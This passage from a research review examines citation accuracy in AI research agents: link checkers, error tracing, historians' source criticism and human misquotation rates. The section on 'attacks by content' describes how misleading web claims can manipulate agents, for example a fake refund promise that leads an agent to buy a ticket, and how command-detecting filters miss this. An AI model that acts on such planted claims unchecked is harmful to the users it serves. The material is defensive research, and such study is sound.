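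The improvement from 16.5% to 95.6% also overstates what a user would gain. The 16.5% covers only titles that a single model gave, which the filter discards. A fairer starting point is the 58% of references that matched across all the models' answers. Many of the rest were probably real papers with garbled details. About 16,900 of the 29,028 unmatched references closely resembled an indexed paper, and when Naser had another model look up 75 such near matches online, 71 turned out to be real.

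Part of the agreement may come from the prompts. Some supplied a list of candidate papers and asked the model to choose five, and models that copy from the same list are likely to give the same titles. Naser doesn't report agreement separately for references the models recalled from memory, where the filter may be less accurate.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the models aren't independent. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%, so agreement within one model family counts for less than agreement between models from different companies. If several published papers contain the same invented reference, models trained on them could all repeat it. Agents that use the same search engine could also agree because they received the same pages. Even when three models all name the same real paper, it may not support the claim.

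A cheaper version of the filter asks one model the same question three times. References that appeared only once matched an indexed paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice. This version removes invented references that vary from one answer to the next, but it would keep an error the model has memorised.

### Finding and replacing dead links

Research agents mostly cite web pages, so Rao and colleagues focused on links. In April 2026 they published results from their Wayback Machine test of ten previous-generation systems, using answers to the research tasks in DeepResearch Bench.

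| System | Links | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
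| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale, which suggests it found real pages through an out-of-date index. None of the dead links from the four smaller OpenAI samples had an archived copy. Those models may have written some links from memory instead of taking them from search results, although each sample had only about 18 to 35 dead links.

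To explain the high rate for Google's agent, Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several pages into a new one as it combines material. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened. The researchers could not inspect either product to confirm these explanations.

The fabrication rates that Rao and colleagues report are less certain than they appear in the table. Counting unarchived pages as fabricated raises the rates, while other choices, such as leaving out pages that block automated visitors, lower them. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the rates may not be lower bounds, although the researchers describe them that way.

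The sample is also smaller than the 53,090 links given in the abstract, since the ten systems in the table account for only 23,269. The larger figure probably includes the 13 systems left out of the analysis. The team excluded three of these because every link appeared to be fabricated, so the range of 3% to 13% omits the systems with the worst apparent results.

Rao and colleagues built a checker called urlhealth that the model can use to repair links while writing. The checker requests each page and labels the link live, dead, likely fabricated or unknown. The model can then replace bad links and check again. The team tested this process on 435 questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by specialists in 32 fields.

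| Model | Dead links without checker | Dead links with checker | Links labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The unknown links came mostly from sites with paywalls or protection against automated visitors. When the team opened 600 unknown links from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same proportion holds here, another 2.2% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, bringing the total to nearly 3%. The paper's detailed results list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely fabricated, which doesn't fit a total of 0.6%. Those results may include links that the model proposed and later removed.

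GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% dead links in this test is also puzzling. It is nearly double the model's 8.5% on the full set of ExpertQA questions, even though urlhealth uses a narrower definition of a dead link. A fall from 8.5% to 3% would still be a large improvement for such a simple tool.

The checker only works if the model acts on its results. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, and 48 fabricated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were dead. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software remove the rejected links instead of relying on the model to do it.

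### Tracing misattribution to a step

A link checker does not detect misattribution, which was far more common than dead links in PwC's test. Defenders of the engineering view therefore need to show that misattribution also has causes they can find.

The most detailed attempt comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who published it in August 2026. They compare each component of an agent only with the material that component received. If a searcher invents a figure and the orchestrator copies it faithfully, the searcher gets the blame. For each sentence that needs a citation, an automated judge works through four tests:

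1. Find every passage in the component's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the component relied on uncited input.
3. Look for a citation on the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is an uncited output.
4. Keep only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these don't support it, the sentence has insufficient citations.

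In the thermostat example, the orchestrator received a note about gas use and wrote a sentence about energy bills. The note doesn't support the change, so the error is a hallucination, even though the link is correct. If the orchestrator had instead repeated a claim about energy bills from a note with no link, the error would be reliance on uncited input.

Insufficient citation is harder for a reader to spot. In one case, AI-Q's researcher wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income and cited the company's press release. The press release gives the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from other documents that the researcher didn't cite. Adding the missing links would fix this without changing the sentence, as a hallucination would require.

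Hirsch and colleagues applied these tests to about 200 sentences from most components of three open-source systems. For components that copy extracts, they checked instead whether each extract still made sense without its context. They also measured the citation recall of the final reports and traced each error in those reports to its origin.

| Measure | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
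| Errors in searcher's extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Errors in searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Errors in planner's output | 22.0% | – | – |
| Errors in researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Errors in reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Errors in orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final-report errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100.0% |
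| Citation recall of final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

AI-Q's researcher made the most mistakes, but only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports were traced to it. This is partly because the orchestrator doesn't use every note, and partly because the tracing method works back from the final report and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the link, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator, so the method probably understates how much the earlier steps contribute.

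The results for MS-Agent are good evidence for the engineering view. Its orchestrator made relatively few mistakes, and 99% of the final-report errors that began there concerned citations. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the internal numbers of the system's notes instead of the web pages the notes were based on. A reader can't follow such a citation, but a programmer could fix it without improving the model.

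TrajectoryKit is a harder case. It uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every step, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations. The orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the weak model caused these errors, which would mean that better citation handling can't fix the system. They did not test this by running the same system with a stronger model.

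The team tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts instead of the researcher's notes, the change that had raised citation precision. The other added "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's instructions. On 50 questions, the extracts raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the instruction raised it to 69.6%. The instruction also raised citation precision. An automated score for overall report quality hardly changed with either repair.

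The five-point improvement took only one sentence, but it could be partly chance. The standard errors on the recall figures are between 3 and 4 points, and the team doesn't report a test that compares results on the same questions before and after. They also didn't try the two repairs together. With either one, about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation still lacked adequate support.

The diagnosis also depends on an automated judge, GPT-5 mini, whose verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences. That is good enough to show that one component is much worse than another, but a developer who followed every verdict would sometimes fix the wrong thing.

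### Showing the model more of each source

Another possible cause of misattribution is that the model is given too little of each page. Chaganti tested this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote cited answers to 63 research questions, each based on a real paper. Chaganti varied how much of each source it received, from the first 400 characters (roughly 65 words) to the first 1,500 (roughly 250 words).

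With the longer excerpts, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. In a second set of runs, where the model received the papers that the original authors had cited instead of its own search results, the share rose from 37% to 58%. A second automated judge also measured improvements, from 44% to 61% in the first set and from 42% to 65% in the second.

Chaganti's result is more direct evidence of a cause than the tracing study provides, because Chaganti changed only how much of each source the model saw and kept the model and questions the same. The result is consistent with PwC's finding that support fell as agents searched more, since searching more adds new sources. Together, the results suggest that developers should give the model fewer sources and longer excerpts, though neither study tested that combination.

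Larger agents may gain less. The first 400 characters of a paper contain little beyond its title and part of the abstract, so the longer excerpts may have helped mainly by reaching the findings. An agent that already reads whole pages wouldn't get that benefit. Even with the longer excerpts, about 42% of the laptop model's cited claims lacked support. Neither Chaganti nor Hirsch and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the effect of these repairs on the best current models is unknown.

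In a separate test with shorter answers, Chaganti also tried repairing the answers after the model had written them, by deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them or attaching them to different sources. All three methods raised the share of supported claims, the usual measure, from 44% to between 66% and 69%. But the answers then cited only 27% to 30% of the papers that the original authors had used, down from 39%. The repairs made the remaining citations more accurate partly by removing evidence that a reader might have wanted.

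## The view that accurate citation is not enough without source criticism

An agent could avoid all the errors described so far and still mislead its readers, because a faithful citation repeats any mistakes in the source. If an agent's sources are right 70% of the time and it reports them perfectly, its claims will also be right 70% of the time.

In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that *Our Virginia: Past and Present*, a fourth-grade textbook, contained the claim that thousands of African Americans fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. Jackson died in May 1863, and the only Confederate order on drafting Black soldiers dates from 1865, seventeen days before Lee's surrender. The author, Joy Masoff, had done her research online, and her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that honours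 Confederate soldiers. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, use the case to introduce a study of how people judge websites. If Masoff had linked her sentence to a page that made the same claim, the citation would have passed all three tests that Onweller and colleagues apply.

People who hold this view want agents to practise source criticism. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) takes its definition of the term from the historians Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, who describe it as choosing reliable sources, reading them reliably and combining them into a reliable account. Citation checks test only whether an agent has read its sources reliably.

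### What historians ask about a source

In 1824 Leopold Ranke, then a schoolteacher, published the critique that set new standards for source criticism. His main target was Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine statesman who wrote a history of Italy covering 1490 to 1534. Guicciardini looked like an ideal source because scholars had long thought the best historian was a general or statesman who had seen events for himself.

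Ranke asked which events Guicciardini had seen himself. Eskildsen (2019) explains in *Leopold Von Ranke (1795–1886)* that the detailed story begins in 1492, when Guicciardini was ten, and that he only entered the service of the Medici family some twenty years later. He had to rely on other writers for the early years, so Ranke discarded those parts as evidence. Ranke still compared the borrowed passages with the originals to see how Guicciardini treated his sources. Guicciardini had reproduced some speeches from other works inaccurately and invented others, and other historians had already copied these speeches into their own books. A historian who quoted an invented speech word for word, with the right page number, would have cited Guicciardini accurately but still have been wrong to treat the speech as real.

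Later textbooks turned such questions into a procedure. Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie* (1903), a German manual of historical method, separates external from internal criticism. In external criticism, the historian establishes what a document is, who produced it and where its contents came from, in order to decide whether it is admissible as testimony at all. In internal criticism, the historian decides whether the events it describes happened, which depends on whether the author could know the truth and wished to tell it.

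The French historians Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, give the fullest list of questions for internal criticism. To judge an author's honesty, they look for motives to mislead:

- a practical advantage, for the author or for a group the author serves
- a rule that forces the author to describe irregular events as regular
- sympathy or hostility towards a party, nation or doctrine
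- vanity
- a wish to please the public
- a wish to tell a better story

To judge accuracy, source critics ask whether the author was well placed to observe the fact, paid attention and wrote it down promptly. They distrust memoirs, which authors often write years after the events. They also ask whether one person could have observed the fact at all. Nobody observes a national total, for example, so they must ask what data the author had and how the author added them up.

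Most statements are not based on direct observation by the person making them. Even a general describing his own battle mainly repeats what his officers told him. Langlois and Seignobos therefore tell the critic to trace a statement back through each intermediary to the person who first made it. The intermediaries have value only as copies, and the critic should discard anything they added. In the thermostat example, a journalist who changed "gas use" to "energy bills" would have added an unsupported claim.

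Source criticism cannot rely on how convincing a page is. Langlois and Seignobos write that "there is no external criterion either of good faith or of accuracy," and they warn that precise detail may only show that the author has a good imagination. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) makes a similar point about AI, whose fluent prose sounds trustworthy whether or not it is right.

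### Why ten sources may be only one

Agreement between sources is evidence only if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A fairly good source then reports it. Sources of that quality are four times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

If a second source of the same quality has investigated independently, its report multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94%. But if the second source copied the first, it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so the odds don't change and the probability stays at 80%. Ten copies wouldn't change it either, while ten independent sources would raise the odds to more than a million to one.

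An evaluator often can't tell whether a source copied. Suppose each source would report the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which gives the same factor of four. If there is a probability *c* that the second source simply copied the first, its report multiplies the odds by:

(*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*))

If there is a 50% chance that the second source copied the first, the factor is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the combined odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The second source then adds less than half of what it would have added if it were known to be independent.

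Langlois and Seignobos reached the same rule without arithmetic. They write that if a hundred authors reproduce one observation, "these hundred copies would amount to no more than one observation". They treat sources as one until the critic has shown that they are independent.

Source critics detect copying by comparing details. Two people who watched the same event will describe it differently, so accounts that give the same details in the same order probably have a common origin. Shared mistakes are especially revealing, as when two neighbouring exam candidates give the same wrong answers. Partial agreement between two otherwise different accounts is therefore better evidence of what happened than a perfect match.

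Sources can also lack independence without copying each other. Three thermostat makers might run separate trials, with different houses and data, and all have the same reason to find large savings. Langlois and Seignobos count observations as certainly independent only if the authors belonged to different groups and worked under different conditions. Few topics on the web have sources that would meet that standard, so in practice an evaluator has to settle for judging how independent the sources are.

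Writing on source criticism itself shows the danger of secondary citation. A list of seven rules, quoted from Howell and Prevenier's 2001 handbook, circulates online as the procedure of Bernheim and of Langlois and Seignobos. The first rule is that if all the sources agree about an event, historians can consider it proved. Langlois and Seignobos tell historians not to draw that conclusion until they have established that the sources are independent. Another rule allows historians to trust the whole of a source when they can confirm parts of it and can't check the rest, but Langlois and Seignobos insist on judging every statement separately. An agent that cited the list for their views would quote it accurately but attribute to them two rules they reject.

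Langlois and Seignobos reject compromise between conflicting sources. If one person says that two and two make four and another says five, the answer isn't four and a half. Similarly, if one source gives savings of 8% and another gives 20%, a report should explain whether they measured different things and, if they didn't, which is more likely to be right, rather than giving "about 14%".

The opposite danger is having only one source, since nothing contradicts it. Langlois and Seignobos complain that historians write more confidently about ancient wars known from a single author than about the French Revolution, which hundreds of witnesses described in conflicting ways. They recommend naming the author in the sentence ("Thucydides states") and claiming no more than that. An agent researching an obscure topic has the same problem, and a bare link at the end of a confident sentence doesn't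 warn the reader that the claim rests on one source.

### Leaving the page to judge it

Historians' training doesn't automatically help them judge websites. Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford students assess live websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations of American children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants had to find out who was behind minimumwage.com. A public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries had set up the site through a research institute it also ran.

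| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for assessing the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken to trace it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

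All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

The fact checkers did better because they read laterally, which means leaving an unfamiliar page after a quick look and opening new tabs to find out what others say about it. One left the College's page after eight seconds, read about the organisation on Wikipedia, and came back to the article about 80 seconds later. He then recognised that the article's advice to schools not to single out any group was an objection to protecting gay pupils in particular.

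Most of the historians never investigated the organisation behind the College's website and judged it by signs of quality on its own pages. Seven of the ten commented on the article's list of references, and several took the citations to real journals as a reason to trust it, without noticing the group's agenda. This should worry anyone who evaluates research agents only by their citations, because a good agent also produces a long list of genuine references.

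Lateral reading also requires some search skill. One historian tried to look up minimumwage.com, but split the name into separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Stanford News (2017) reports that some participants clicked on the highest-ranked result without understanding how website owners influence the ranking. An agent that checks a company by searching for its name could likewise retrieve ten pages that the company wrote itself. Outside opinions, like corroborating sources, have to be independent of the source being checked.

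The study drew criticism for its small sample. In Poynter (2017), Wineburg replied that few people work as full-time fact checkers, and that he had recruited highly skilled people to learn how they work. This is a fair defence of the choice of participants, but it doesn't show how well their technique works on other material. Both tasks used sites that looked more neutral than they were, which is where lateral reading should help most. When the source is a trial from a well-known university, a reader can find out who published it in seconds, but still has to read the trial to judge whether the researchers measured gas use correctly.

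### Turning the criteria into tests

Intelligence services have long had to grade reports from sources they can't fully trust. NATO forces use a scheme, often called the Admiralty Code, that gives each report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the number grades the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge. An improbable rumour from a usually reliable source gets B5, while a report from an unreliable source that other sources have confirmed gets E1.

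Grading the source and the information separately stops an analyst from believing a claim just because a respected source made it, or dismissing it just because a disreputable one did. But an analyst who mistakes a copied claim for independent confirmation will still give a 1 to information that deserves a 3, so someone has to check that the sources are independent before assigning the number.

An evaluator can apply the historians' criteria to an agent's report one claim at a time. Utrecht University's *History Research Guide* phrases several of them as questions for students: whether the author had first-hand experience, whether they knew enough about the subject, and whether they had a hidden agenda. The tests below add a result that an evaluator could record.

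| Criterion | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Follows the claim back to whoever first made it | Share of claims for which the report cites the origin |
| Closeness | Checks whether that person observed or measured the fact, and how soon they recorded it | Share of claims that rest on direct knowledge |
| Competence | Compares the author's data and expertise with what the claim requires | Share of claims whose author could not have known |
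| Motive | Finds out who published and paid for the source, and what they gain if readers believe it | Share of self-interested claims for which the report mentions the interest |
| Independence | Groups the sources cited for a claim by origin | Number of separate origins behind each claim |
| Conflict | Searches for well-placed sources that disagree | Share of conflicts that the report mentions and explains |
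| Single source | Identifies claims with only one origin | Share of these that name the source in the sentence |

A report might give six links for the 8% saving: the trial, three news articles about it, a manufacturer's page quoting it, and a separate study by an energy company. All six support the sentence, so citation precision is 100%, but they trace back to only two origins. If the odds start even and each origin multiplies them by four, the probability that the claim is true is 94%. Counting all six links as independent would give odds of 4,096 to 1, or 99.98%. The energy company may also have an interest in the result, in which case even 94% is too high.

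The number of origins is a better measure than the ratio of origins to links, because an agent could get a perfect ratio by citing a single source for every claim. An agent can similarly inflate citation precision by citing only when it is sure. The evaluator should not demand several origins for every claim, since one official timetable is enough to establish when a train leaves.

*Evidence Explained*, a guide to citing historical sources, rejects scoring altogether, on the grounds that researchers can't decide what to believe by giving pieces of information numerical values and adding them up. This is a good argument against a single reliability score, in which a well-known publisher could offset an obvious conflict of interest. It is weaker against recording the answer to each question about a source separately, because a reader can then see that a claim is close to its origin but comes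 from someone with a motive to exaggerate.

Separate answers are useful only if evaluators can agree on them. Wineburg and McGrew's results are encouraging, since two people who scored about a quarter of the data agreed 92% of the time. But they were marking answers to three tasks against a prepared scheme. Tracing the origin of an arbitrary claim is harder, and a fair test of agreement would have two evaluators do it independently before anyone used the scores to rank agents.

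### Source criticism as a defence against false content

Schlichtkrull, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that agents need source criticism for their own security. Many existing defenses look for hidden commands, such as a line of text telling an agent to transfer money. But an attacker doesn't need a command if the agent accepts claims without checking them. For example, a website could promise to refund 90% of the price of an air ticket after three days, and an agent looking for cheap flights might buy one there. A filter that looks for commands would miss the promise because it doesn't contain one. Schlichtkrull calls this an attack by content.

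He proposes that an agent handle doubtful claims as a professional fact checker would, by choosing which claims are worth checking, searching for other evidence, assessing the sources, deciding what to believe and explaining the decision to the user. He argues that the agent has to look elsewhere for evidence because true and false claims can look the same on the page. Langlois and Seignobos and the fact checkers at Stanford also concluded that outside evidence is necessary.

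To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4, ten each on charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each, an agent's search has returned a misleading document, and the model must decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. He tested 19 models with the document alone, with an added sentence refuting it, with an added critical description of its source, and with both additions.

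| Model | Document alone | With refutation | With source warning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Without help, the 19 models passed the document on 88.6% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate. For every model, the warning about the source worked better than the refutation of its claims, at least with the wording Schlichtkrull used.

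The experiment shows that models will act on source criticism but not that they can do it themselves, because Schlichtkrull gave them the verdict on each source. All the documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, may have done so well partly through general caution. A better test would mix in honest documents from unfamiliar sources and count how many the model wrongly rejects.

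The results cover models from 2024 and 2025, not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Schlichtkrull doubts that scale alone will solve the problem, because in several model families the smaller models were less vulnerable. Automated fact-checking can't guarantee a solution either. He puts the accuracy of the best systems on real-world claims at 60% to 65%, and an attacker could plant false evidence where those systems search.

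### Bias, context and prestige

Schlichtkrull himself raises the objection that judgements of credibility reflect prejudice. He cites research finding that journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women, a bias that probably carries over into the data used to build fact-checking systems. An agent that learned from such ratings could systematically ignore people whom others already ignore.

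That is a strong reason not to give agents a ready-made list of trusted names. It is a weaker objection to asking what a source was in a position to know, which can favour people with little status. A patient describing a side effect is closer to the event than a doctor who heard about it later. An evaluator can also test for prejudice by changing only the author's name on a document and seeing whether the agent treats it differently. An agent that made no credibility judgements still wouldn't be neutral, because it would depend on a search engine's ranking. Even so, someone has to decide whose interests count as suspicious, and OsloMet's *Theoretical Foundations of Digital Source Criticism* starts from the principle that every source has a tendency, however reliable it seems. An evaluator who mentions the motives of companies but not those of campaigners or governments would introduce a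 new bias.

Critics also point out that a source's reliability depends on the claim it is used to support. A manufacturer's website is probably the best source for the dimensions of its thermostat but a poor one for how much money the thermostat saves. Langlois and Seignobos criticise historians who divide authors into trustworthy and untrustworthy and then believe everything the trustworthy ones wrote. Ranke came closer to that mistake when he decided that Guicciardini's inventions made the man himself untrustworthy. An evaluator should therefore grade a source for a particular claim and use a score for an entire website only as a starting point.

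Prestigious sources get things wrong too, as Ranke showed with Guicciardini, and source criticism began as an attack on misplaced respect for such sources. Paolo Giovio, a physician who had collected reports from participants and eyewitnesses, came closest to passing Ranke's tests. Official documents need similar care, since Langlois and Seignobos note that the rules for drawing them up encourage small falsehoods about dates, times and who was present. An evaluator who simply rewarded citations to government reports and famous journals would therefore be measuring deference to authority rather than source reliability.

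The most practical objection is that source criticism takes too much work. Langlois and Seignobos expected a critic to apply their questions more than a hundred times per page, and relied on habit to make this quick. For an agent, every extra search uses more resources. Kubsch recommends checking claims more closely the more unreliable they are likely to be, since a user who checks everything repeats the work that the AI was supposed to save. Schlichtkrull would also consider how much harm a false claim could do.

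Too much suspicion of sources also leads to errors. The French scholar Jean Hardouin distrusted ancient texts so much that he attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks. A similarly suspicious agent would discard a sound local study because it did not recognize the publisher. The report's remaining citations could all still be accurate, so checking them would not reveal the omission.

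## Whether agents cite less accurately than human authors

Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. In medicine, where researchers have counted these errors since the 1980s, about one citation in six is wrong. Published error rates for agents are often higher, but few studies have measured people and agents in the same way. In the best of these, the agent made fewer errors than the people.

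### How often medical authors misquote their sources

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated an error rate of 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). A "quotation" in this research is any claim with a reference attached, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words. Raters compare each claim with its source.

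Most of these studies grade errors much as De Lacey and colleagues did when they checked major medical journals in 1985. A major error seriously misrepresents the source. For example, one article stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong without contradicting the claim. For example, one article referred to 42 patients when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary citations as errors, such as when an article cites a review for another paper's result.

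Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0% of quotations contain major errors, 7.8% contain minor ones and 5.3% are secondary citations. These rates add up to more than the overall error rate of 16.9% because they come from different sets of studies, and only 18 of the 46 studies reported secondary citations. In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the article's message and only 5% as negligible.

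Raters mostly agree on which quotations are wrong. Seven studies reported kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it averaged 0.73. If two raters each mark 17% of quotations as wrong, they will agree on 72% by chance, and a kappa of 0.73 means they agree on about 92%. Raters seem to agree less on minor errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) found only one study that reported kappa separately for them, and it was 0.26.

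The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, although journals have moved online and sources have become much easier to look up. Journals with a higher impact factor had only slightly fewer errors. Long reference lists don't seem to be the problem, since fourteen studies found no association between the number of references and the error rate, and only two found one. Agents may differ from people here, because support for their citations fell in PwC's test as they searched more, though the number of searches isn't the same as the length of a reference list.

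### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

The same two researchers had estimated an error rate of 25.4% in their 2015 review. Their later figure is lower mainly because they used a different denominator.

Authors often cite the same reference several times, and each citation counts as a quotation. An article with 100 references, 156 quotations and 25 errors has an error rate of 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. Most of the early studies reported only the number of references, and the 2015 review mainly used that number. For the 2025 review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in 22 studies that hadn't reported it, using an average of 1.56 per reference. When they applied the new method to the 28 studies in the 2015 review, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

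Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction. He found 804 errors for 3,337 references across 15 studies, or 24.1 errors per 100 references. Where a study didn't count quotations, he used a ratio of 1.66 per reference. He estimated a total of 5,535 quotations, which gives an error rate of 14.5%. About two thirds of the errors were major. He counted secondary citations separately, at 10.4%, because the claim may still be right.

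| Estimate | Studies | Errors divided by | Secondary citations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | Included if reported | 25.4% |
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | Excluded where possible | 21.5% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | Quotations, partly estimated | Excluded where possible | 14.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025, older studies only | 28 | Quotations, partly estimated | Included if reported | 17.0% |
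| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotations, partly estimated | Included if reported | 16.9% |

Mogull's correction may go too far. It assumes that raters checked every quotation of each reference and counted every error, but some studies reported only one result per reference. An ophthalmology study, for example, reported on the first quotation of each of 200 references and found 50 errors. That is an error rate of 25%, but the correction lowers it to 15.1% by assuming 332 quotations.

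The 2025 review shows a sign of the same problem. The 24 studies that needed no estimate had an average error rate of 21.5%, compared with 12.7% for the 22 that did. Baethge and Jergas take this to mean that their method is conservative. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a human error rate of about 20% is as defensible as one of 17%.

Error rates also vary widely around the average. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find any rate from 5% to 46%. Mogull cites two orthopaedics studies that examined similar journals but found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. For the two journals that both studies examined, the rates were close (22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other), so the choice of journals probably explains more of the gap than differences in how strict the raters were.

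### Why 17% and 23% to 61% can't be subtracted

In PwC's test, between 23% and 61% of the frontier models' citations failed to support their claims. This range and the 17% figure for medical authors measure different things, so the gap of 6 to 44 percentage points between them doesn't show how much less accurately agents cite.

| | Medical authors | Agents in PwC's test | Effect on the comparison |
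|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Major and minor errors and, in many studies, secondary citations | A page that contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, or an uncertain judge | Uncertainty counts against agents, secondary citations against people |
| Unit | One claim and its reference | One link and the sentence it follows, plus any uncited sentences before it | Probably makes agents look worse |
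| Who decides | Specialists, usually two | A language model | Unclear |
| Text | Articles published after peer review | Unedited output | Probably makes people look better |
| Sources | Mostly journal articles | Web pages of all kinds | Unclear |

The two sets of rules can give the same citations quite different scores. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 70 are sound, 8 contain major errors, 6 contain minor errors and 4 are secondary. The other 12 support their sentences only together with a second link. A medical rater who reads the two sources together would accept those 12 and record 18 errors. PwC's judge, which scores each link separately, could fail the 12 but would pass the secondary citations. It would then record 26 errors, or 20 if it passed the minor errors as "consistent" with the page. A rater who counted only major errors would record 8.

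Editors and peer reviewers may catch few misquotations, since error rates are only slightly lower at the leading journals. Revision can also create errors, because authors sometimes rewrite a passage without updating its references. None of the three reviews measured human first drafts, so it is unclear how much publication improves on them. The studies also rarely looked at review articles, the closest human equivalent of an agent's report.

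A closer comparison is possible within biomedicine. In Jeong's test, 10.6% or 15.9% of the real citations did not support their claims at all, depending on the judge. The most comparable human figure, the 8.0% rate of major errors, is about 3 to 8 points lower. Strict judging could explain some of the gap, since Jeong's human reviewer rejected fewer citations than either judge. The difficulty of the unsolved questions could also explain some of it.

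The human figures come only from medicine, so they are weak evidence about history, law or journalism, where authors cite different kinds of sources and have different rules about when to cite.

### People and agents under the same rules

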